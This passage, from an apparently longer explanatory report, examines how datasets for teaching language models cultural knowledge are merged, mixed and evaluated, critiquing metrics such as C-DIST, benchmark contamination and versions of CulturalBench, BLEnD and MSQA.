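People can restore some of this wording by hand. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited model-written text put back British conventions and added religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. It is easier to avoid the loss by standardising only a copy of each answer. The builder can use the copies to find duplicates and count agreement, and train the model on the contributors' own words.

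### When merging helps

Training on every answer separately would also train the model on mistakes. People misremember, joke and generalise from a single holiday, and software makes errors in extracting what they write. CultureBank's extraction model filled in its fields correctly only 82% of the time. Merging can make a dataset much more accurate. If each report about a custom had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of five reports would be wrong only about 6% of the time.

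This calculation does not hold when the mistakes have a common cause. Shi and colleagues warn that people tend to post about a culture when something has surprised them, so the data underrepresents ordinary habits and may reinforce stereotypes. Five tourists who agree may just be repeating the same cliché, so agreement among residents is better evidence.

Unmerged anecdotes can also create stereotypes. If a dataset contains only one story about a wedding in a small community, a model may treat that family's choices as the community's custom and mislead users. Deleting the story because nobody else mentioned it could lose a real custom, so the dataset's builder could ask other members of the community whether it describes a common practice, a family tradition or a mistake.

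A better rule is to merge reports only when they describe the same practice in the same place, and to record how many people gave each version. The builder can then use the level of agreement to decide how to word the answer, rather than whether to include it. If 18 of 20 residents describe a custom, the answer can attribute it to most people in the region. If eight describe one custom and seven another, it can mention both. The builder can hold back a single report until other residents have checked it. This takes more work than applying one threshold to the whole country, so it makes sense to start with subjects such as festivals and food, where the INDICA results suggest that a national threshold would remove the most.

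## Setting the training mixture

Developers rarely train a model on cultural examples alone. They also have to choose the *training mixture*, meaning which kinds of cultural material to include, how much of each, and how much general material, such as maths problems and summaries, to add. Two developers with the same examples can end up with quite different models if one adds encyclopedia articles or leaves out the maths.

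### Ten adapters and three sources

*From Surveys to Narratives* directly compares sources of cultural training data. The researchers started from CultureLLM's method, which turns averaged survey answers into training examples, and tested whether other material would keep cultures more distinct. They defined ten cultures by language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Greek, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. For each, they trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that can be attached to a model without changing its own parameters.

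The adapters were trained on World Values Survey answers, one Wikipedia article per culture, NormAd, or a combination of these. NormAd, the etiquette test, works as training material because each entry gives background on a country's manners, a short story, and an explanation of whether the character behaved acceptably.

For some adapters, the survey answers and the Wikipedia article covered different countries. The Spanish adapter combined answers from Argentina and Mexico with the 76-sentence article "Culture of Spain". The Portuguese adapter combined answers from Brazil with an article on Portugal, and the English one combined American answers with an article on England. The number of NormAd samples also varied, from 239 for Arabic to 27 for Korean.

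The researchers then tested every adapter on every culture, using 68,607 texts. Most tasks were to decide whether a post was offensive, hateful or biased. If training had worked as intended, each adapter would do best on posts from its own culture. The researchers separately used MMLU to test general knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics.

### A score for distinctness, and its flaw

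To summarise the results, the researchers devised a score called C-DIST, for cultural distinctiveness. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score of the adapter for culture $i$ on the test for culture $j$. With $n$ cultures,

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}.$$

Each fraction compares an adapter's result on its own culture's test with the best result that any adapter got on that test. Here is an invented example with three cultures:

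| Adapter | Korean test | Turkish test | Greek test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Turkish | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Greek | 40 | 45 | 40 |

The Korean and Turkish adapters are the best on their own tests. On the Greek test, the Turkish adapter gets 50 and the Greek adapter only 40. So

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{60}{60}+\frac{50}{50}+\frac{40}{50}\right) \approx 0.93.$$

If all three adapters behave identically, every column contains the same number three times, each adapter ties for best on its own test, and C-DIST is 1.0. A high score therefore does not prove that the adapters differ, though a low score does show that some adapters do worse than others on their own tests.

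This flaw affects the published results. When the researchers trained Llama's adapters on survey data alone, the Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten tests, including the Arabic and Turkish ones. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were best on their own tests. Adding NormAd raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89, but then only the Spanish adapter was best on its own test.

C-DIST rose because most adapters got closer to the best result, on other cultures' tests as well as their own. When each score is divided by the best in its column, as in the formula, the adapters' average on the other nine cultures' tests rose from 0.72 to 0.81. (Two columns of the published table have no entry of 1 and need rescaling first, which also reproduces the reported C-DIST of 0.89.) The gap between the own-culture and other-culture averages, which would be zero for identical adapters, grew from 0.04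 to 0.08. The adapters became more specialised, but much less than the rise in C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 suggests.

### A third source that did not help

The researchers repeated the experiment with three models and six mixtures:

| Training data | C-DIST: Llama | C-DIST: Gemma | C-DIST: Qwen | MMLU: Llama | MMLU: Gemma | MMLU: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
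| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Surveys and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
| Surveys and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Training on surveys and NormAd gave a higher C-DIST than training on surveys alone in all three models. Adding Wikipedia then lowered C-DIST by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08. With all three sources, C-DIST was level with surveys alone for Llama and lower for Gemma and Qwen.

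These figures do not support the conclusion in *From Surveys to Narratives* that adding Wikipedia and NormAd consistently improves distinctness. Of the nine results for mixtures that add data to the surveys, four are higher than surveys alone, four are lower and one is equal. The claim holds for NormAd but not for Wikipedia. The mismatched articles may partly explain the Wikipedia result, although the researchers did not test this. They report using a single random seed, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be chance.

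The broadest mixture gives the highest general-knowledge scores in two of the three models, but these scores partly measure whether a model answers in a usable form. After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave invalid answers to 72% of the MMLU questions and Gemma to 83%. With surveys in the mixture, neither model gave any invalid answers. Survey questions are multiple-choice, like those in MMLU, so they probably kept the models picking an option. A source can therefore be worth including because it teaches the answer format, even if it adds little local content.

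The same caution applies to the offensiveness tests. Llama's average rose from 29.6 with the survey adapters to 40.9 with the survey-and-NormAd adapters. But Llama gave invalid answers to 21% of these questions without any adapter, and the survey-and-NormAd adapters cut that to 9%. Gemma and Qwen, which gave fewer invalid answers, did slightly better on average with no adapter than with any of the six mixtures. Spotting an insult also requires only narrow cultural knowledge, so an adapter could improve at it without learning how people in one Korean province differ from those in another.

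### One adapter for all ten cultures

These comparisons vary the kind of source but not the number of cultures trained together. In a side experiment in the same paper, which comes closer to testing the effect of that number, the researchers trained a single adapter on the pooled survey data for all ten cultures.

With the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the pooled adapter beat the separate ones on nine of the ten tests and raised the average score from 28.0 to 34.6. With the base version, which had only been pretrained, the average hardly changed, from 27.2 to 27.4. Scores rose for five cultures and fell for the other five. Arabic rose from 17.2 to 33.4, while Greek fell from 36.1 to 15.1. Greek was also the only culture whose score fell with the instruction-tuned version.

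Pooling looks harmless if only the base model's average is considered. But the experiment cannot show that the other nine cultures caused the Greek loss, because the pooled adapter also trained on roughly ten times as much data as each separate adapter.

### Keeping the general data and adding markers

A developer could raise the share of cultural material in the mixture by removing everything else. Sahu and colleagues tried this with the cultural tags from their audit. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci, the general instruction set, into 66 other languages. Of the resulting 3.1 million examples, about 475,000 had a cultural tag. The researchers then further trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model that was already instruction-tuned, on only the tagged examples.

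The researchers also tried keeping all 3.1 million examples and adding *markers*, short labels in the training text that named the subject, task, language, place and category of cultural content. For a request to write a formal email to a boss in Korea, the place would be Korea and the category would be "dynamics". They put markers after each request and again before its answer, so the model learned to produce labels before answering.

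Users will not type these markers, so the model must also work without them. The researchers therefore used *dropout*, which means randomly deleting part of the input during training. They removed every marker from the request in half of the examples, and also randomly removed about half of the markers from each example. When a marker was missing from the request, the model had to infer it from the user's words.

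The table shows the change in percentage points on five tests. The first column of results compares the further-trained model with the original Tiny Aya. The second compares two versions trained from the base model on the same examples, one with markers and one without.

| Test | Cultural examples only | All examples with markers |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
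| BLEnD (everyday local facts) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| MGSM (maths) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Filtering lowered the model's maths score by five points. The markers did much better without removing any data. But the eight-point gain applies only when the model answers immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, the version with markers scored lower on NormAd, at 64.7% against 68.6%. Perhaps writing the labels is a brief form of reasoning, which adds little when the model reasons anyway. All of these figures come from single runs.

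Markers also did not make up for a weaker mixture. The version with markers scored 47.3% on BBQ, far below the 67.0% of the original Tiny Aya, whose developers used a larger and better-tuned set of examples.

The BLEnD result matters most for local detail because BLEnD requires particular facts, while a model can often pass NormAd by combining general politeness with a hint about the country. When asked in the local language, the version with markers correctly answered 60.4% of the questions about the United States and 7.7% of those about Ethiopia. The version without markers correctly answered 61.2% and 10.4%. A marker that signals a question is about Ethiopia cannot supply an Ethiopian fact missing from the training examples, and translated English prompts would contain very few such facts.

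Markers might be more useful in a dataset with real local material. Sahu and colleagues give countries, such as Korea and Australia, as examples of place labels. A dataset builder who has recorded a province or community could use that as the label, so that the model learns to link a custom to the place where people follow it. This seems worth trying, but the country-level results do not show that it would work.

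### Changing the amount of data or the number of cultures

To find out whether breadth itself costs local detail, one would like to change the number of cultures and nothing else. Arithmetic prevents this. A dataset with $n$ cultures and $m$ examples for each has

$$N = n \times m$$

examples in total. Raising $n$ means either raising $N$ or lowering $m$. Two experiments are therefore necessary, one that holds the total fixed and another that holds the number per culture fixed.

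The experiments in *CARE* come close to the first of these, on a small scale. The dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Nine models answered them, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then paired the best and worst answers to each question for preference training.

Native speakers supplied knowledge that would have been hard to scrape. International students wrote many of the questions on norms and everyday habits, based on things that had surprised them or other people abroad. Chinese annotators could answer 96% of the questions about Chinese social norms without looking anything up. When the researchers searched Google for the same questions, the best pages averaged only 2.7 out of 10.

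Training on the Chinese pairs raised Llama's score on questions about Chinese culture from 3.8 to 4.9. Two translated general-purpose sets of about the same size gave scores of 3.3 and 4.2. When the researchers trained models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the Chinese pairs, a quarter was enough to help, and scores generally kept rising with more data.

They then kept the total number of pairs fixed and varied which cultures the pairs were about. In Chinese, they trained Llama on 675 pairs about Chinese culture, 675 about other cultures, or an even mix of the two. They did the same in Arabic with 547 pairs.

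| Training pairs | Chinese, own culture | Chinese, other cultures | Arabic, own culture | Arabic, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own culture only | 4.87 | 4.70 | 3.51 | 3.40 |
| Other cultures only | 4.69 | 4.85 | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| Half of each | 4.94 | 4.87 | 3.54 | 3.12 |

Replacing half of the local pairs with foreign ones did not measurably lower local scores. The researchers describe the mixed sets as better, but advantages of 0.07 and 0.03 on a ten-point scale are too small to distinguish from chance with about 150 test questions. Oddly, in the Arabic results, training only on other cultures produced the worst score on other cultures.

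This is modest evidence that foreign examples don't always crowd out local ones. But it concerns national cultures, and the researchers deliberately left out topics that divide people. A model could keep its score on widely shared Chinese customs while losing what it had learned about Sichuan. None of the experiments described here varies the number of cultures, say from five to twenty to eighty, while keeping the dataset the same size and then tests regional knowledge. The effect of covering as many countries as CultureInstruct's 183 therefore remains unmeasured.

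### Which examples deserve the space

Once the size is set, a developer can still favor some examples over others. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined whether properties of the text could guide that choice. For each of three languages, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, they measured ten features of 9 to 13 datasets, including vocabulary range, repetition and similarity of meaning. Because many of these features rise and fall together, they used principal component analysis to condense them into combined scores, and kept three per language. They then compared these scores with the results of models trained on each dataset, 160 models in all.

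Some correlations were strong, but they differed between models. In Arabic, a score for surface variety in the text correlated at 0.82 with Mistral's result on a test of exam questions, while Llama's result on another benchmark correlated with a different score. With only nine Arabic datasets, a single comparison would produce a correlation of about 0.67 by chance one time in 20, and the researchers made many comparisons.

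The follow-up experiment is more informative because it controls for size. It used subsets of about 2,000 examples from Arabic datasets, some chosen for high or low values on one of the combined scores and others chosen at random. Examples with a rich vocabulary gave better average results than random ones in all three models, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Choosing examples dense in meaning helped Llama a little but hurt the other two, and choosing for surface variety hurt all three.

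News articles on many topics can also have a rich vocabulary, so vocabulary is not a direct measure of local detail. Still, the finding gives developers another reason to be careful with automatic rewriting and deduplication. It is also a reason not to choose data by one general measure of "diversity", since what helped one model sometimes hurt another.

A developer can also look for variety among people. For Re³Culture, the dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, researchers recruited more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants answered questionnaires on general values and then ranked the values that mattered in specific situations. On the researchers' measure, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, and whole cultures by 0.354.

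If that pattern is general, adding older people from a country already in the mixture could bring in nearly as much variety as adding another country. But it may not be general, because China, Japan and South Korea share Confucian influences and so probably differ less than countries chosen from around the world would. The researchers also studied people's values, not training mixtures, so applying their result here is an inference.

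Re³Culture also helps to explain why surveys alone make weak training material. A participant's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a specific situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the four cultures, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but ranked self-direction well above conformity in personal life choices. An example that records only "values conformity" omits the situation in which this was true, which scenarios like those in NormAd include.

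Adding more general preference data would mostly teach a model to be helpful. The same researchers analysed PRISM conversations about values and controversies, in which users had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. In *CARE*, annotators rated cultural appropriateness specifically, which may be one reason why a small number of examples had an effect.

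### Cultures that no dataset covers

Any training mixture will leave out some communities. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) therefore argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that developers should worry less about adding cultures and more about how a model handles an unfamiliar one. They reason that any combination of traits such as region, religion, age and occupation can form a group with its own customs, so the list of cultures has no natural end. Customs also change, so even a complete list would go out of date.

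Saha and colleagues illustrate the problem with an intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It has learned how two pairs of shipwrecked friends write to each other and can impersonate the people on the far island. Then a third pair arrives, with different shared memories. If the octopus answers in the old patterns, the newcomer soon notices that something is wrong. They compare this to a model that gives fluent but mistaken answers to a user from a poorly covered culture. Periodic retraining on new cultural datasets helps only until the next pair arrives. The octopus would do better to notice that the messages no longer fit, keep the conversation going, and learn the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

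Saha and colleagues call this skill *meta-cultural competence* and divide it into two parts. A model needs to recognize that practices vary, even where it has not learned each variant. The whole system also needs to show users where its output is uncertain and request the missing information efficiently.

They offer a way to measure the first part, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a model gives each possible answer $d$ a probability $p(d)$, the entropy is

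$$H = -\sum_d p(d)\log_2 p(d).$$

About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left, so a well-informed model asked which side people drive on, with no country named, should have an entropy of about 0.92 bits. If the question names Kenya, the entropy should fall to nearly zero. One experiment tested a small Llama model on 25 everyday questions, with and without the names of five countries. Naming Iran lowered the model's uncertainty on only 24% of the questions. Naming India or the United States, the countries where the model did best, lowered it on 48%.

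The demonstration counts any fall in uncertainty as a success, even if the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. It also works better for driving, where each country has one rule, than for customs that vary within a country. For example, a well-informed model should stay uncertain about gifts for new parents even when the question specifies India.

The argument for continuing to collect cultural knowledge is that it is practical and its results are easy to test. Saha and colleagues call this short-sighted because it cannot keep pace with an endless list of cultures. Still, cultural knowledge is hard to do without. In *CARE*, preference training did little for models that started with little of it. Mistral's score on Chinese cultural entities, for example, fell from 3.0 to 2.4.

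Asking the user also works only when the user knows the answer. A nurse who asks a model how to greet a patient's family from northern Ghana is asking because she doesn't know. And if models ask questions mainly about the cultures they have learned least about, people from those cultures will have to keep explaining themselves, while Americans get an answer straight away.

Saha and colleagues are right that no collection will be complete, but their proposal works better alongside local data than in place of it. Developers can train for both by including examples in which a good answer includes a question about which region the user means before any advice. If they have recorded places and levels of agreement, they can use those records to find the questions that need such answers.

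## Reading a gain on cultural benchmarks

The models that Pham and colleagues tested improved on almost every cultural benchmark after training on CultureInstruct and the public datasets added to it. These results strongly support broad coverage. But some of the gain could have other causes, and most of the tests could not have detected a loss of local detail.

### The case for breadth

The table shows results for two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training. Higher scores are better on every test except the last, which measures how far a model's answers are from survey respondents' answers.

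| Test | Task | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | multiple-choice questions about many countries | 47.6 → 67.5 | 48.8 → 59.5 |
| CANDLE | multiple-choice questions about cultural common knowledge | 77.8 → 88.0 | 72.2 → 79.8 |
| EtiCor, Middle East and Africa | judge whether a statement about etiquette suits the region | 72.5 → 78.7 | 59.5 → 73.0 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Japan | match national survey answers | 65.7 → 63.8 | 66.1 → 59.5 |

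All seven models in the study improved on CulturalBench, by 9 to 20 points. On etiquette, the gap between Llama's best and worst regions fell from 26 points before training to 13 afterwards. Another test, in Arabic, measures whether a model is more likely to complete a sentence with a Western or an Arab name or item. After training, all seven models were less likely to use the Western ones, even though the training data, CultureInstruct, is in English. People in regions that models serve badly would probably notice improvements like these.

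The models date from 2024, and more recent results are also positive. In *C-Mining*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on 50,000 instructions that a language model wrote around Wikipedia topics that cluster within one language, such as *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a social and moral order in ancient China. On a stricter version of CulturalBench, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34.8% to 40.8% and Qwen3-32B from 44.6% to 47.0%. When the researchers used random Wikipedia topics instead, Qwen3-32B fell from 44.6% to 43.3%. The choice of topics therefore matters, and adding instructions about the world is not enough by itself.

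### When training and test data share a source

CANDLE is a collection of 1.1 million statements about cultural habits, extracted from web text. Pham and colleagues used it as one of the ten datasets for training their document classifier, added its training set to the models' training data, and then evaluated the models on its test questions. Some of the gain on CANDLE may therefore come from familiarity with its sources, topics and phrasing. None of their other tests was among the ten datasets.

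The seven models gained an average of 12.8 points on CulturalBench but only 4.5 on CANDLE, so familiarity with CANDLE cannot explain all of the gains. However, the models already scored between 67% and 89% on CANDLE, which left less room for improvement. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from CultureInstruct. The researchers added four public datasets, which could contain more examples than CultureInstruct's 430,000 pairs, and the paper reports no results for models trained without them.

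Developers try to keep test questions out of training data through *decontamination*, a search for overlap between the two. Pham and colleagues removed any generated pair that shared a run of ten words with a test item. For items of three to nine words, they looked for an exact match. They also removed pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more to a test item. The paper does not describe these checks for the public datasets.

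Such rules find copies but miss most rewordings. One CulturalBench question is about what Singaporeans use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues. A training sentence about diners who leave tissues on a table to reserve it would contain the answer without sharing ten words with the question, and its similarity could easily be below 0.90. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for eight-word matches and acknowledges that it will miss paraphrased or translated test items.

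Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the effect of such rewordings on coding and reasoning tests. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words. No single standard method would have removed more than 6.5% of those they found. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, but did not change on a related test. This suggests that the model got better at MuSR but not at reasoning. The evidence is limited, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related test, and in a similar experiment with coding problems the gain did carry over.

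Overlap means something different for cultural facts, because a model that learned about the tissue packets from a paraphrase has still learned the custom, and a visitor to Singapore will benefit. But people treat a score on a few hundred questions as an estimate of how well the model would answer thousands of others, and that estimate is too high if the training data covered the tested customs better than the rest. A developer can also fit the data to the test without sharing questions between them. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) describes training examples aimed at the 16 regions and 13 languages in BLEnD, the benchmark it then uses for testing. A gain on BLEnD would be weak evidence of improvement in other regions.

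### Small losses and a smaller gain

Etiquette scores for North America and Europe fell slightly in three of the four models tested. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.4 to 83.4, Llama 3.1 70B from 85.9 to 85.5, and Qwen2 72B from 86.6 to 85.4. The paper's text also reports a fall for Qwen2 7B, but its table shows a rise from 84.8 to 87.8.

Pham and colleagues suggest that broad multicultural training may sometimes conflict with the nuances of a particular region. General forgetting during training could also explain the loss, since the same models did worse on tests unrelated to culture. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 80.1% to 73.1% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Either way, gaining 13 points where a model is weak seems to justify losing two where it is already strong.

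To limit the forgetting, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on a mixture of CultureInstruct and about 300,000 general examples. This restored some of the general ability but reduced the cultural gains. Llama's improvement on CulturalBench shrank from 10.7 points to 4.0, and Qwen2's from 19.8 to 14.4. Developers of general-purpose assistants would probably use a similar mixture, so the smaller gains are a better guide to what users would get.

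### What the question format can register

The same knowledge can produce very different scores depending on how it is tested. Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 77.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from BLEnD. In *CulFiT*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave the same model BLEnD questions in local languages and had it write short answers. Its scores averaged 42% across 16 countries and regions, ranging from 79% for the United States to 11% for Ethiopia.

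Part of the difference comes from the answer options. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes a competition based on BLEnD in which the multiple-choice questions are in English and each option represents a different country or region. A model can recognise which of four dishes sounds Ethiopian without being able to name an Ethiopian dish.

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *CulturalBench* to be a harder test. Contributors wrote questions from their own experience and revised them so that a language model would answer wrongly. Five people from the relevant country or region then answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. The benchmark has 1,696 English questions about 45 countries and regions. A simple program that ignored the questions and picked the option whose vector was closest to that of the country's name still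 scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers therefore made a second version, CulturalBench-Hard, in which a model judges each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version and 61.4% on the hard one. Humans scored 92.4%. The drop does not show how much o1 had been guessing, because a model that got 88.5% of the individual judgments right, with errors spread at random, would get all four right only about 61% of the time.

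Because of these changes, scores published under the name CulturalBench may not be comparable. Here are four for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, without any cultural training:

| Source | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | early version, multiple choice | 48.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | later version, multiple choice | 66.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | hard version | 37.4 |
| Chiu and colleagues | hard version, 1,696 questions | 36.0 |

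The two multiple-choice scores differ by 18 points, nearly as much as Qwen2 7B gained from training. Pham and colleagues cite *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which introduced the early version of the benchmark. Nearly all the scores they report are consistent with a test of 252 questions. A test of that length would have about eight questions for each of 30 countries, too few to judge a model's knowledge of any one country.

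### How a score can rise while local answers disappear

The following example, again about Vietnamese Lunar New Year cakes, is constructed rather than taken from a benchmark. Suppose a model answers three questions before and after training on a large dataset that mentions only the square northern cakes.

| Question | Before training | After training | In the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four foods do Vietnamese families eat at Lunar New Year? | mooncakes (wrong) | square rice cakes (right) | yes |
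| What shape are the cakes in Hanoi, in the north? | square (right) | square (right) | no |
| What shape are the cakes in Can Tho, in the south? | cylindrical (right) | square (wrong) | no |

The model's benchmark score rises from zero to one. A developer who sees only that score will correctly conclude that the model has learned more about Vietnam, but will miss that it now gives people in the south the wrong answer. Nobody has shown that training on CultureInstruct had this effect, and the tests its developers used could not have shown whether it did.

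An agreement rule makes such losses harder to detect because it removes many questions on which people differ. Chiu and colleagues had more than 3,000 questions before the final vote and dropped over 40% of them. They acknowledge that their country labels may hide diversity. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they saved some questions from removal by asking members of the relevant group, such as people living in Wales. Their recruitment platform had no such categories for most other countries.

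CulturalBench includes 142 questions with more than one accepted answer. On the hard version, the models averaged 20.9% on these questions, compared with 49.6% on questions with a single answer. For people, the gap was only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on one answer. A developer could report scores on these questions separately to check whether cultural training makes this tendency worse.

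Of the tests that Pham and colleagues used, only GlobalOpinionQA measures disagreement within a country, because it compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of survey respondents. The reported results cover the United States, Japan, Germany and China, none of which is among the countries that models serve worst. A model can also match respondents more closely without knowing more about their country. For example, if respondents split evenly between two answers, a model that had always chosen the first would match them perfectly if it began choosing at random.

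### An anthropological critique

AlKhamissi and colleagues reviewed 20 benchmarks and identified six recurring problems. Many tests draw on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban. Some treat nations as cultures, and many let a few annotators stand for a whole group. Others reduce moral judgments to survey scales, treat the majority's answer as correct, or leave out the situation that gives a custom its meaning.

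Their table of results marks the first problem in nearly every benchmark, the reliance on annotators in most, and assumed consensus in only six. Six is probably an undercount, because CulturalBench requires four out of five people to agree but is not among them. The table also does not mark CulturalBench as treating nations as cultures, although Chiu and colleagues list its country labels as a limitation.

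AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmark builders to work with social scientists and local communities from the start. They also recommend recording where people disagree and accepting several correct answers. They would replace isolated questions with scenarios, to test how a model handles competing norms. For example, a scenario might describe a dinner where a guest's religion conflicts with the host's idea of hospitality.

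The critique is convincing about what current tests leave out, but it is less clear how much the omissions affect comparisons between models. The researchers chose the 20 benchmarks by hand and did not test whether a benchmark built their way would rank models differently. Their recommendations would also make scoring slower, because a person would have to judge how well a model handled a situation such as an awkward dinner, while a computer can score multiple-choice answers.

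### Scoring answers in the model's own words

*CulFiT* offers a partial solution. Feng and colleagues used a language model to divide a reference answer and the tested model's answer into short factual claims, then counted the matches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching claims in the model's answer}}{\text{all claims in the model's answer}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference claims that the model's answer covers}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

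The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a reference answer contains four claims: Vietnamese families eat sticky-rice cakes at Lunar New Year, they offer the cakes to their ancestors, the cakes are square in the north, and they are cylindrical in the south. A model that gives only the first two claims has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Leaving out the regional details lowers its score here, but would not lower it on a multiple-choice test about the whole country.

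The researchers trained models on about 62,000 examples, many of which included a critique of the model's earlier answer. They then tested the models on 1,104 open questions:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 → 74.7 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 64.5 → 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.0 → 72.2 | 68.8 → 67.6 | 66.8 → 68.8 |

Most of the gain was in precision. The models made fewer claims that were missing from the reference answers, but Llama covered only slightly more of the reference claims and Qwen2.5 covered slightly fewer. Recall is the more relevant measure for local detail. Precision can even fall when a model adds local detail, because a true regional fact counts as an error if the reference answer omits it.

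The test also resembles the training data. The researchers built the training and test sets with the same method, a language model wrote the reference answers, and the F1 score was used to choose examples for preference training. The results on outside tests are therefore more persuasive. On BLEnD's short-answer questions, each model improved in 15 of the 16 countries and regions. Llama's score rose from 8.3% to 12.3% for Ethiopia and from 12.4% to 20.1% for West Java, in Indonesia.

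Llama also rose from 72.4% to 81.2% on CANDLE, slightly more than it gained from the much larger CultureInstruct mixture. Feng and colleagues used CANDLE as a source for their training data too, so both gains involve overlap between the training data and the benchmark. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer doesn't need hundreds of thousands of examples for a gain this large.

### Questions written in each language

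*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problems of translated questions by using 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 language groups, including Thai, Korean and Malay. Models write free-form answers. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the answers to the 913 non-English questions, so a model could rarely rely on English sources alone.

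In MSQA results published in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 21 models with a score of 68.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 was second with 55.6. Strong results on other tests did not guarantee a high rank on MSQA. One version of Qwen3.5 Plus ranked second on two general factual tests, one in English and one in Chinese, but eighth on MSQA.

Scores also varied by language within a single model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese. The Chinese score may understate what the model knows, because the scoring also penalises a model for declining to answer. Yet someone preparing for a funeral in another country is better off with an admission of uncertainty than a confident mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39% of the questions overall and had the lowest share of wrong answers, 22%.

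Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, including its own, but human checkers agreed with its decisions in 98% of 600 cases. The question format is a bigger limitation for local detail, because every question must have a single answer that does not change over time. A question can test a local fact by specifying a region, but the format excludes customs with several correct answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how models handle disagreement. The test also omits Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish.

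### A checklist for judging a claimed gain

- **Find the exact version and format.** Compare scores only if the questions, language and answer format are the same. An improvement in written answers is stronger evidence than one in multiple choice.
- **Convert the gain into questions.** For a score near 50% on a test with $n$ questions, the margin of error is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. That is 6 points for 252 questions and 31 for a country with only ten. Gemma 2's gain of 0.2 points on CANDLE's 500 questions was a single extra correct answer.
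- **Look for the test among the training sources.** Check the datasets used to filter, generate and supplement the examples, and whether the developer searched all of them for reworded test questions.
- **Ask for a second test with different sources.** When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on CultureLLM's survey-based data, its score on CulturalBench-Hard rose from 34.8% to 39.0%, but its BLEnD score fell from 77.1% to 74.8%.
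- **Compare with other training data of the same size.** A model trained on random topics or general instructions shows how much of the gain comes from extra training or practice with the format.
- **Check the mixture that users will get.** The developer should repeat the test after adding general examples, and report any loss of other abilities.
- **Read the results by place.** An average can rise while one region falls, and a label such as "Middle East and Africa" combines dozens of countries.
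- **Check whether the test could reveal a local loss.** It needs questions whose correct answers differ within a country, such as the one about cakes in Can Tho. Without them, a higher score is evidence of better national knowledge only.

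## Testing whether local detail has survived

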